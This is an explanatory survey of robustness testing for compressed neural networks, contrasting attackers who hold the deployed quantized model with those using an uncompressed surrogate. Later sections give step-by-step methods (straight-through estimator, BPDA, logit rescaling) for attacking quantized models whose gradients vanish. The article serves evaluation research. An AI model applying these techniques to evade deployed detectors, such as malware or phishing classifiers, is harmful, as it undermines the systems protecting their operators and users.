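# Adversarial evaluation of compressed neural networks: attackers who know the deployed model and attackers who use an uncompressed surrogate

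## What is a compressed network, and how is its robustness tested?

A neural network computes its output by multiplying and adding numbers, most of which are weights learned in training. Developers usually train in 32-bit or 16-bit floating point on powerful servers. Before release, they often compress the network, which means shrinking it so that it fits on a phone, a camera or a microcontroller, or costs less to run in a data centre. The network that comes out of training is called the original model, and the compressed network that people use is called the deployed model.

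A compressed network usually has almost the same accuracy as the original. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) compressed a small image classifier from 32 bits to 8, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, fell from 88.3% to 87.5%. The two networks are still different functions, and can disagree even on ordinary inputs. Robustness testing measures how often a network fails on inputs chosen to make it fail. Since an attacker could use either network to choose those inputs, a tester has to say which one was used.

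### Quantization

Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits by rounding them to a grid. For example, if the grid has a step of 0.01, a weight of 0.503 is 50.3 steps, and the device stores the integer 50. To use the weight, it multiplies 50 by the step and gets 0.50, an error of 0.003. Rounding alone never causes an error of more than half a step. But an 8-bit signed integer only runs from −128 to 127, so this grid covers −1.28 to 1.27, and a weight of 1.9 is clipped to 1.27. A wider step avoids that clipping but makes the rounding coarser. With 4 bits there are 16 grid points instead of 256, so the step has to grow to about 0.17 to cover a similar range, and every weight between 0.425 and 0.595 comes back as 0.51.

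Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, give the general form:

$$x_{\text{int}} = \text{clamp}\left(\text{round}(x/s) + z;\ 0,\ 2^b - 1\right), \qquad \hat{x} = s\,(x_{\text{int}} - z)$$

Here $s$ is the step (usually called the scale), $b$ is the number of bits, and clamp limits values to the grid's range. The zero-point $z$ is the integer that represents a real zero; the worked example uses signed integers and a zero-point of 0. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts memory fourfold and, by their account, the computation needed for matrix multiplication sixteenfold.

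Two deployed models made from the same original at the same bit width can still be very different networks, depending on how the weights were rounded. Krishnamoorthi (2018), in *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference*, rounded the weights of MobileNet, an image classifier built for phones, to 8 bits in several ways. Accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection fell from 70.9% to 0.1% with one scale for each layer, but only to 70.4% with a separate scale for each filter inside a layer.

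Quantized networks can also differ in which values the developer rounds. Weight-only quantization rounds the weights but leaves the activations, the values that layers pass to one another for a given input, in floating point. This saves storage and, in its simplest form, needs no data. Rounding the activations too lets the chip compute entirely in integers, but the developer then has to run sample inputs through the network to find the activations' range. Krishnamoorthi found that about 100 small batches were enough.

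Microcontrollers of the kind Costa and Pinto study use 8 or 16 bits for both weights and activations. In language models, usually only the weights are rounded, because memory traffic limits how fast these models produce text. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) describes weight-only rounding to 3 or 4 bits as a standard deployment technique. Four-bit activations are the current research target, and *PhaseQuant* (2026) describes them as harder to achieve because activations change with every input and token. The distinction matters a lot to an attacker, because a network with only its weights rounded still responds continuously to small changes in its input, whereas rounding the activations makes the response change in steps.

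Quantization methods differ in when the rounding happens. Post-training quantization rounds the finished network, which Nagel and colleagues say is enough in most cases at 8 bits. Quantization-aware training rounds inside the training loop. On each pass, the software uses rounded values to compute the loss, which measures how wrong the output is. It then adjusts a full-precision copy of the weights, so that adjustments too small to change a rounded weight still add up.

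Training relies on gradients, but the gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere. The standard workaround is the straight-through estimator, which treats rounding as the identity function when computing gradients. Quantization-aware training helps mainly at very low precision. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) singles out 4-bit integers as the case where it often recovers the accuracy that post-training rounding loses. It also makes the deployed model less closely related to the original, because the extra training changes the weights, so they are no longer just rounded versions of the original ones.

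### Pruning and distillation

Pruning sets weights to zero. The classic method, from *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), is to train the network, remove every weight whose size falls below a threshold, and retrain what remains. Without the retraining, accuracy drops sharply. Developers can remove small weights individually or, as *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) explains, remove whole rows, columns or neurons based on the summed size of their weights. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2020), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, cite a ninefold reduction in the number of parameters for AlexNet and a thirteenfold reduction for VGG16, two well-known image classifiers.

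Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2006 that fitted a small model to the predictions of a large ensemble. The usual version today comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The student learns from all the teacher's class probabilities, softened by a temperature $T$ that divides the network's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. Raw scores of 6, 3 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.00 at a temperature of 1, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 3. The softened probabilities show which wrong classes the teacher scores as close to right, information that a label alone leaves out. A student may have a different architecture from its teacher, in which case their weights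 do not correspond, whereas quantized and pruned networks stay much closer to their originals.

### Adversarial examples and how to compute them

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a network give a wrong output. In most research it is an ordinary input $x$ with a small change. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change, so the altered input $x'$ must satisfy $\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon$ in a stated norm. The most common choice for images is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which limits the change to each pixel value separately. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, which people generally don't notice.

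*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a single weighted sum to explain why such a small change can have a large effect. If an input has $n$ values and the weights have average size $m$, then moving every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With weights of average size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the shift is about 47, though each value moves by only about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum much less, because the changes to individual values mostly cancel out.

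A deep network is more complicated than one sum, but over short distances its loss behaves enough like one for the trick to carry over. Their fast gradient sign method computes

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights and $y$ the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ is a list with one slope for each input value, showing how the loss would respond if that value rose slightly. The attack takes one step, using the whole budget, in whichever direction raises the loss.

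Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the image back within the budget if a step takes it outside. For example, *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) used up to 20 steps of one brightness level each, with a budget of 8 levels.

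PGD became the standard robustness test largely through the work of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their networks ran in floating point and had informative gradients, so the conjecture may not hold for a network that rounds its activations.

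Both attacks depend on the gradient because it shows how to change each input value and takes little computation. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all 150,528 slopes in one backward pass through the network. Without it, an attacker could change each value slightly in turn and rerun the network, but this would take about 150,000 runs per step. If the network rounds its activations, the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. Since the sign of zero is zero, the update rule then leaves the image unchanged.

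More steps make an attack stronger against the model that supplies the gradients, but not necessarily against other models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked the classifier ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16/255. One step fooled it on 49.2% of images and ten steps on 99.6%. Against VGG-16, the same one-step images succeeded 54.6% of the time and the ten-step images only 36.5%.

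### Two ways to score an attack

Adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its goal, and here the choice of denominator changes the figure. In the definition of Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, an attack that aims at any wrong answer has the success rate

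$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[C(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ C(x_i') \ne y_i\right]$$

where $C$ is the classifier, $N$ the number of test inputs and $M$ the number that it classified correctly before the attack. Wang and colleagues instead divide by all adversarial examples and count every misclassification.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images. The original model classifies 900 correctly and the deployed model 800. An attack makes each model misclassify 60% of the images it had classified correctly, and the images it already had wrong stay wrong.

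| | Original model | Deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 900 | 800 |
| Correct under attack | 360 | 320 |
| Adversarial accuracy | 36% | 32% |
| Success rate, out of images correct at first | 60% | 60% |
| Success rate, out of all images | 64% | 68% |

The attack was equally effective on both models, but two of the three measures make the deployed model look more fragile because they include the accuracy it had already lost to compression. The distortion is minor when that loss is as small as the 0.8 points in Costa and Pinto's classifier, but at very low bit widths or under heavy pruning it could account for an entire reported difference.

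Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, count only images that the attacked model classified correctly before the attack, so its existing errors don't count as successful attacks. Hao and colleagues test only on images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly, which gives all the models' success rates the same denominator. This also excludes the images on which the original and deployed models already differ, and those may well be the easiest to attack.

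### What the attacker wants, can do and knows

These scores mean little without a threat model, which states what kind of attacker the test assumes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack), such as getting a malicious program classified as harmless. Capabilities cover what the attacker can alter, which is usually the input, within a budget, though an attacker with access to a device's memory might flip bits in the weights.

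*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) defines an attacker's knowledge as what the attacker has access to or knows about, and separates it from capability, which is what the attacker can change. Knowledge may include the architecture, the weights or the training data. For a quantized network, Costa and Pinto add the scales and zero-points.

Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume an attacker who knows the system completely, because secrets about how a defence works tend not to last. Researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker knows the model's weights. The term is ambiguous for a compressed network, because the attacker might have the weights of either the original model or the compressed one. Zhao and colleagues describe both cases. In the first, someone buys a product, extracts the compressed model and computes a direct attack,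 meaning an attack on the deployed model itself. In the second, a firm compresses a publicly available model for its devices, and an attacker downloads the public version, computes an attack on it and applies the result to a device. This is a transfer attack, and the model used in place of the real target is called a surrogate.

An attacker can compute the attack on the compressed model itself or on the uncompressed original, and sometimes the choice barely affects the result. *AERIAL* (2026), which tests networks that decode brain recordings, reports that an 8-bit model has an adversarial accuracy of 22.57% when the attack is computed on it directly and 22.78% when the attack is computed on the 32-bit original.

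Costa and Pinto got a very different result with the gradient-free Square attack, which changes random square patches of an image and keeps the changes that increase the classifier's error. When they computed the attack directly on their 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier, its adversarial accuracy was 82.3%, not far below the 87.5% it scores without an attack. Adversarial accuracy was 29.9% when they computed the attack on the 32-bit original and then applied it to the same 8-bit classifier.

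## What can an attacker know about a compressed model?

Costa and Pinto got two very different results for one 8-bit classifier because their attackers had access to different models. One could query the deployed model and read its scores, while the other had the 32-bit original to work on. The usual labels for attackers leave out which model the attacker has, so a list of what an attacker might have is clearer.

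### The items of knowledge

For a compressed model, seven items matter:

- the original weights, which are public if the developer started from a model that anyone can download
- the compression method, including whether the developer went on training the network afterwards
- the settings, such as the bit width or the share of weights removed, and the calibration data, meaning the sample inputs that the developer ran to find the range of the activations
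- the deployed weights with their scales and zero-points
- the runtime and hardware, which determine the exact arithmetic, for example where the device rounds intermediate results
- the training data, or other data of the same kind
- query access, meaning that the attacker can submit inputs and see the answers

A product that accepts queries may return only a label, scores for the top few classes, or a score for every class. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2024) treats this feedback as a separate part of the threat model, alongside the amount and quality of the attacker's own data. Scores are much more useful to an attacker than labels because they show whether a small change to the input has helped, even when the label stays the same.

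Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, would also count what the attacker knows about the system around the network. If a phone crops and rescales a photo before classifying it, an attacker who knows every weight but nothing about the cropping has only limited knowledge of the system.

An attacker who has some of these items can get others from them. Anyone with the deployed weights and a working runtime can query a private copy without limit and read every score, even if the product displays only a label. Post-training quantization is a fixed calculation, so an attacker who has the original weights, the method, the settings and the calibration data can repeat it and get the deployed model. Without the calibration data, the attacker can usually still reproduce weights that were simply rounded, but has to estimate the activation ranges. Quantization-aware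 training is much harder to repeat because the result also depends on the training data and on random choices made during training.

An attacker with the original model can sometimes rebuild the deployed model exactly, but an attacker with only the deployed model can at best approximate the original. In a quantized network with a step of 0.01, a weight stored as 50 could have been anything from 0.495 to 0.505, and one clipped to 127 could have been any number above 1.265. In a pruned network, the attacker can tell from a zero that the developer removed a weight there, but not what the weight was. A distilled student may not contain any of its teacher's weights.

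### Three ways to classify attackers

Zhao and colleagues classify attacks by which model the attacker uses to compute them and which model the attacker wants to fool. Two of their scenarios have already come up. In one, a buyer extracts a compressed model and attacks it directly. In the other, an attacker downloads a public original and transfers the attack to a device running a compressed version. In the third scenario, the attacker has the compressed model and wants to fool the hidden original. They imagine an alarm company that puts a compressed intruder detector in cheap consumer cameras. An intelligence agency buys one, works out how to evade it, and tries the same method on government equipment built from the same original.

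In *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies*, Rezaei and Liu (2019) find the problem interesting when the attacker has one version of the model, compressed or uncompressed, and attacks the other, because an attacker with access to the target needs no special method. They think it is reasonable to assume that attackers can get the compressed version, because it runs on devices that customers own.

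This scheme has the advantage of always naming both models, but it leaves out most of the other items. For example, an attacker who downloads the public original may or may not know how the firm compressed it, and one who does know could build a much better surrogate.

Hao and colleagues divide attackers differently because their attack has an unusual goal: to fool the deployed model while the original's output stays correct. Their white-box attacker therefore has both models. Their semi-black-box attacker has only the deployed model, having extracted its weights, scales and zero-points from a device, and trains a full-precision surrogate for the original. Their black-box attacker has neither model and trains a surrogate for each.

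The semi-black-box attacker knows more than the name suggests. Hao and colleagues made their original models by fine-tuning public TensorFlow networks, and where possible this attacker's surrogate starts from the same public weights. The attacker also has 12,811 ImageNet photographs, none of which were used in the fine-tuning. This setup seems realistic for an attack on a firm that adapts public models, but less so for an attack on a firm that trains its own network from scratch.

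Costa and Pinto define their three attackers by what each knows about the model under attack. The white-box attacker has its architecture, weights, scales and zero-points. The gray-box attacker sees only class probabilities, and the black-box attacker sees only the final label. All three know that the network is quantized and have the test data.

Costa and Pinto never run a white-box attack on a quantized network in their experiments. They argue that the number format on their microcontrollers rules out an exact gradient, so they compute these attacks on the 32-bit original and transfer them to the quantized networks. Their white-box results therefore apply to an attacker who has the original model. The only attacks they run directly on the quantized networks are ones that need just the model's outputs.

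### One label, several attackers

Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, also call their attacker white-box, but say that the attacker does not know the weights of the victim's original model and instead trains a surrogate for that model on the same dataset. Elsewhere they justify the threat model by noting that the weights of large networks are often public, and they describe an adversary with access to the original model.

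An attacker who trains a surrogate on the right data can differ greatly from one who has the original model that the developer compressed, because the surrogate may be a poor substitute for that model. When Zhao and colleagues trained a small digit classifier twice from different random starting weights, only 7% of the adversarial examples made on one copy with the DeepFool attack also fooled the other.

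At the other extreme, the white-box attacker in *Security Analysis and Enhancement of Model Compressed Deep Learning Systems* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) has the compressed network, the uncompressed network, the training data and the test data. The paper studies compression that makes random groups of weights share a single value.

The table compares these attackers. "Yes" means the authors grant the attacker the item or it follows from something they grant, "no" means they withhold it, and a dash means they don't specify. The authors don't mention calibration data in any of these threat models.

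| Attacker | Original weights | Method and settings | Deployed weights and scales | Device in hand | Training data | Queries to the deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, compressed to compressed | – | yes | yes | yes | – | own copy |
| Zhao and colleagues, original to compressed | yes | – | no | – | – | – |
| Zhao and colleagues, compressed to original | no | yes | yes | yes | – | own copy |
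| Hao and colleagues, white-box | yes | yes | yes | – | – | own copy |
| Hao and colleagues, semi-black-box | no | yes | yes | yes | similar data | own copy |
| Hao and colleagues, black-box | no | method only | no | – | similar data | scores |
| Costa and Pinto, white-box | – | yes | yes | – | – | own copy |
| Costa and Pinto, gray-box | – | only that it is quantized | no | – | – | scores |
| Costa and Pinto, black-box | – | only that it is quantized | no | – | – | labels |
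| Vora and colleagues, white-box | no | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Liu and colleagues, white-box | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | own copy |

An attacker might extract a compressed model's weights and scales from a phone but have neither the original uncompressed model nor the training data. Costa and Pinto would call this attacker white-box, and Hao and colleagues would say semi-black-box. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, would say gray-box, its term for an attacker who knows a model and its parameters but not its training data.

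The box terms are also used inconsistently outside research on compression. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from the main security conferences of 2019 to 2021. They found that Shan and colleagues used "white-box" and Hui and colleagues used "gray-box" for nearly the same attacker. They recommend dropping the box terms and stating whether the attacker's knowledge of each component of the system is perfect, limited or zero. They also want authors to say whether "access" means reading or writing, and exactly what output the attacker sees. For a compressed model, where "white-box" can mean four different things, a description in this style might read "perfect knowledge of the original weights, zero knowledge of the deployed weights, label-only queries".

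### Why a transfer attack limits what a direct attack can prove

Once the target is fixed, some comparisons between attackers follow from logic alone. Let $C_D$ be the deployed classifier and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ the test inputs, with correct labels $y_i$. Its worst-case accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly however an attacker uses the budget:

$$A^*(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\lVert x' - x_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\left[C_D(x') = y_i\right]$$

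A transfer attack $T$ produces one altered input $T(x_i)$ for each test input, within the same budget. The accuracy under that attack is

$$A_T(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[C_D(T(x_i)) = y_i\right]$$

The minimum is taken over a set of inputs that includes $T(x_i)$, so no term in the first sum can exceed the matching term in the second. Therefore $A^*(\epsilon) \le A_T(\epsilon)$. The direct attacker could also have used any input that a transfer attacker finds. The argument doesn't depend on the surrogate, so it holds whether the attacker computed $T$ on the original, a distilled copy or an unrelated network.

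Suppose a deployed model classifies 600 of 1,000 test images correctly under a direct attack and 400 under a transfer attack with the same budget. Its worst-case accuracy at that budget is then at most 40%, and the 60% mostly reflects a weak direct attack. If it classifies only 250 images correctly under both attacks, its worst-case accuracy is at most 25%. By the same reasoning, Costa and Pinto's 8-bit classifier has a worst-case accuracy of at most 29.9% at the transfer attack's budget. If the direct attack had the same budget, the classifier's 82.3% accuracy under that attack is very weak evidence of how robust it is.

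The inequality holds only if both attacks use the same test inputs, budget and norm. The input that the deployed model receives must also stay within that budget. Costa and Pinto convert images altered on the 32-bit model into 8-bit or 16-bit integers before using them, and such rounding could push a value slightly past the limit.

This ordering is guaranteed only for an ideal attacker who can search every input within the budget. No real attacker can, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and a budget of 8 brightness levels allows up to 17 settings for each, which makes about $10^{3780}$ candidate images. Real algorithms check a tiny fraction of these, usually guided by the gradient. If rounding has made the deployed model's gradient useless, such an algorithm cannot search effectively even with all the weights, while the same algorithm run on the original model may succeed easily.

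Researchers have also mistaken the failure of standard gradient attacks for robustness in uncompressed networks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes defences that caused this failure, and reports that adapted attacks circumvented seven of the nine defences one leading conference had accepted that year. When a transfer attack beats a direct attack on a compressed model, gradient masking is the first thing to suspect.

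An attacker who has both the compressed and uncompressed models can avoid the problem by running both attacks and checking on a private copy which altered input works. Someone with only the deployed model can't do this, even though the successful inputs exist. Even an attacker who knows the weights may not know the exact function the deployed model computes. The attacker can convert the stored integers back to floating point and attack the result, but Costa and Pinto regard this as another transfer attack because the device uses different arithmetic.

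### Should a test assume that the attacker knows everything?

Security analysis traditionally assumes that an attacker knows everything about a system except a small secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer, held that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captures the machine. Only the key then has to be secret, and a leaked key is far easier to replace than a leaked design.

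A compressed network has nothing that works much like a cryptographic key. Its bit width and rounding rules are part of the design. Its weights may be secret, but they are often the same in every unit sold, and the maker can replace them only by shipping another network, which may well have similar weaknesses. A developer may still test against Costa and Pinto's gray-box attacker, who doesn't know the scales and zero-points, but under Kerckhoffs's principle the developer shouldn't count on those numbers staying secret.

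Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, write the attacker's knowledge as a list, $\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$, of the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A hat over a component means that the attacker knows it only in part. No component has a hat when the attacker has perfect knowledge, and all four have one in the "zero-knowledge" case. They note that even a zero-knowledge attacker knows something, because an image classifier takes pixels as input and its task reveals what kind of pictures it learned from. A compressed model needs two entries for trained parameters, but this list has only one.

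Biggio and Roli base their argument for worst-case testing partly on a case from 2013. Šrndić and Laskov had built a detector for malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious examples. They attributed this to the detector being nonlinear. Biggio's group then showed that a simple gradient-based attack could evade nonlinear classifiers, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to evade PDF detectors of this kind. Biggio and Roli conclude that surviving an attack designed for something else is not meaningful evidence of security against a stronger one. The same reasoning applies to a compressed model that survives attacks designed for its uncompressed original.

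NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, gives much the same reason for white-box tests. It says they rest on very strong assumptions but show how a system fares against a worst-case adversary and whether a defence works. It calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have.

Even black-box attacks may be harder than they look. According to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, a 2025 workshop paper, researchers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacks did worse against real cloud services.

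Apruzzese and colleagues start from what attackers do in practice. In a 2023 talk, they reported searching a public database of AI incidents and finding none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained about 9,000 phishing pages that had left a security company's detector uncertain in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and others used tricks that are decades old.

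Their explanation is that attackers choose the working method that takes the fewest resources. Researchers usually measure those resources by counting queries, which leaves out human effort. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted its final solution on day 42. The third-place team used 608 queries and had finished by day 12.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) likewise argues that real attackers have no access to the gradients of a deployed network intrusion detector, which isn't designed for outsiders to query.

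There are two reasons to be careful about applying this to compressed models. First, most of the evidence comes from systems that run on the operator's own servers, where outsiders may not learn that a model has processed their input. Those systems are very different from a network inside a camera that anyone can buy. Second, attackers who don't compute gradients may still know the weights. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best instead of following a gradient. Someone with a private copy of a quantized network could do the same, and might have to if its gradients are useless.

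The absence of known incidents is weak evidence too, since a successful adversarial example may leave nothing to identify it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

The two camps disagree less than the title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* suggests. Hyrum Anderson co-wrote both that paper and the NIST taxonomy. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may properly assume an attacker has perfect knowledge. But they argue that companies have limited budgets and should deal with likely attacks first, and that reviewers shouldn't reject a defence just because its authors tested it against a weaker attacker.

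One of their own reviewers argued, rightly, it seems, that it is reasonable to claim a defence holds against attackers who can only send queries, but unreasonable to rely on one that works only because attackers don't know what the defender is doing. A firm that quantizes a public model and then reports robustness only to attacks computed on the public version comes close to relying on such a defence, because its safety depends on attackers not running the same quantization software themselves.

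## How is a quantized model attacked directly when its gradients vanish?

If a quantized network rounds its activations, its exact gradient is zero almost everywhere, so even an attacker who has every weight can't simply run PGD on it. Attackers can get around this in several ways, but some of the evidence that quantized networks are robust comes from attacks that used none of them.

### Why the gradient disappears

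Suppose a device rounds one activation to the nearest 0.1. Every value between 0.35 and 0.45, such as 0.42, becomes 0.4, so the output's slope is zero over that range. An attacker who tries to measure the slope at 0.42 by shifting the value by 0.01 in each direction also gets zero, because 0.41 and 0.43 both become 0.4.

Near an edge, the measured slope is too large. Starting from 0.445, moving down by 0.01 gives an output of 0.4 and moving up by 0.01 gives 0.5. The output rises 0.1 over a distance of 0.02, a slope of 5, while the staircase's overall slope is 1. Averaging over many starting points helps, because a probe of this width crosses an edge 20% of the time, and 20% of 5 is 1. A wider probe also works. Moving 0.05 each way from 0.42 gives outputs of 0.4 and 0.5 over a distance of 0.1, a slope of 1.

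Gradient masking means a model looks robust only because its gradients are useless to the attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* calls gradients "shattered" when an operation such as rounding makes them wrong or nonexistent. Gradients can also vanish or explode in a very deep computation, or become unreliable because the model behaves randomly.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, warn that masked gradients still give a false sense of security about quantized language models on local hardware. One workaround they list is to average gradients over random variations of the input. Against rounding, this works only with measured or approximated slopes, because the exact gradients are all zero and so is their average.

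Pruning doesn't cause this problem. *Spear* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) represents a pruned network's weights as the original weights multiplied by a mask of ones and zeros. If an activation was $3x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and pruning removes the small weight, it becomes $3x_1$. Its slope with respect to $x_1$ is still 3, so PGD runs as usual. Weight-only quantization also leaves the gradients usable, because the weights are already fixed numbers when the attacker computes slopes with respect to the input. Rounding a pruned network's activations brings the problem back.

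### Putting a slope back

The simplest remedy is the straight-through estimator, which quantization-aware training already uses. Suppose the activation is twice a pixel value, and the network's score for the correct class is five times the rounded activation. The true slope of the score is 5 × 0 × 2, or zero. If the attacker pretends that rounding has a slope of 1, the answer is 5 × 1 × 2, or 10, which means that lowering the pixel should lower the score. The attacker then moves the pixel down in steps of 0.01:

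| Step | Pixel | Activation | Rounded activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The first three steps don't change the score, so an attacker who kept only changes that lowered it would have rejected the first step. The approximate slope keeps the attack moving in a useful direction until the activation crosses an edge between quantization levels.

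To do this for a whole network, the attacker builds a fake-quantized copy in ordinary training software. It rounds values as the device does but stores the results as floating-point numbers, so 0.42 becomes the float-32 number 0.4. The attack then goes as follows:

1. Multiply the stored integer weights by their scales to get floating-point weights.
2. Wherever the device rounds an activation, quantize it with the same scale and zero-point and immediately convert it back.
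3. Run the image forward through this copy and compute the loss.
4. Backpropagate, using a slope of 1 for rounding and usually 0 for values that the grid has clipped.
5. Take a PGD step, repeat, and test the final image on the real integer model.

*Obfuscated Gradients* generalizes the trick under the name Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. If a network $f$ receives its input through a step $g$ that has no useful slope, and $g(x)$ is close to $x$, then

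$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker computes the gradient of $f$ at the rounded input and uses it as the gradient at the unrounded input. For a step that changes its input more drastically, the attacker can use the slope of any similar smooth function. The attacker makes this replacement only in the backward pass. Using the smooth function in the forward pass too made the attack useless or many times less effective, because the attacker was then optimizing against a different network. Because the gradients are approximate, the attack often needs more steps. The method takes very little programming, and the attack toolbox *advertorch v0.1* (2019) includes a wrapper for it.

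The same paper tested the method on a defence that is itself a kind of quantization. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of bits, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The defence's designers combined it with adversarial training (training on attacked images), and their own direct attack left 80% adversarial accuracy. Attack images computed on an ordinary adversarially trained network left only 67%, a sign that the direct attack was weaker than it could have been. A direct attack with an approximate backward pass then reduced accuracy to 30%.

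### Scores too large for the attack

Gradients can also vanish in a network that doesn't round its activations. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, studied binary networks, whose weights are all −1 or 1, including a ResNet-18 with floating-point activations. Under a 20-step PGD attack with perturbations of up to 8/255, this network had 26.98% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.00% for the floating-point version. Its accuracy was still 17.91% when the attack was restarted from 20 random points.

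The gradients can vanish when the network converts its raw scores into probabilities. Suppose there are ten classes, and the correct one scores 200 while the others score 50. Each wrong class has a probability of about $10^{-65}$, which is too small for a 32-bit float, so the computer stores 0 for the wrong classes and 1 for the correct one. Backpropagation starts from the difference between these probabilities and the correct answer. That difference is exactly zero, so every gradient computed from it is also zero.

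Gupta and Ajanthan multiply the raw scores $a$ by a positive number $\beta$ before computing the probabilities:

$$p(\beta) = \text{softmax}(\beta a), \qquad \nabla_x L = -(y - p(\beta))^T\, \beta J$$

Here $y$ is the label vector, with a one for the correct class and zeros for the other nine, and $J$ contains the derivatives of the raw scores with respect to the input. The scores keep their order, so the network predicts the same class. With $\beta = 0.045$, the scores in the example become 9 and 2.25, the correct class gets a probability of about 0.99, and the gradient is no longer zero.

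If $\beta$ is too small, however, it shrinks the slopes in $J$ to almost nothing. One of their two methods starts from a $\beta$ that brings those slopes to a moderate size, then checks that the correct class's probability is at least $\rho$ below 1. For $d$ classes and a gap of $\gamma$ between the highest and lowest scores, this is guaranteed if

$$\beta < -\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{\rho}{(d-1)(1-\rho)}$$

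They use $\rho = 0.01$, which in the example gives a limit of about 0.045. Their other method tries a range of values for each image and keeps the one that makes the gradient most sensitive to small changes in the input.

Both methods reduced the binary ResNet-18's accuracy to 0.00%. On a VGG-16 with binary weights and activations, accuracy was 78.01% under plain PGD, but 0.01% and 0.02% under the rescaled attacks. The rescaled attacks made little difference to an adversarially trained binary network, lowering its accuracy from 41.34% to 40.76% and 40.67%. This control suggests that the attacks expose gradient masking without destroying real robustness.

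Rescaling by $\beta$ leaves a slope of exactly zero unchanged, so an attacker facing rounded activations also needs the straight-through estimator.

### Searching without a gradient

An attacker can also use the model's outputs instead of backpropagation. How well this works depends on the size of the input changes the attacker tries. The ZOO attack measures the slope for one input value at a time by taking a small step in each direction, so it has the same problem as the 0.01 probe.

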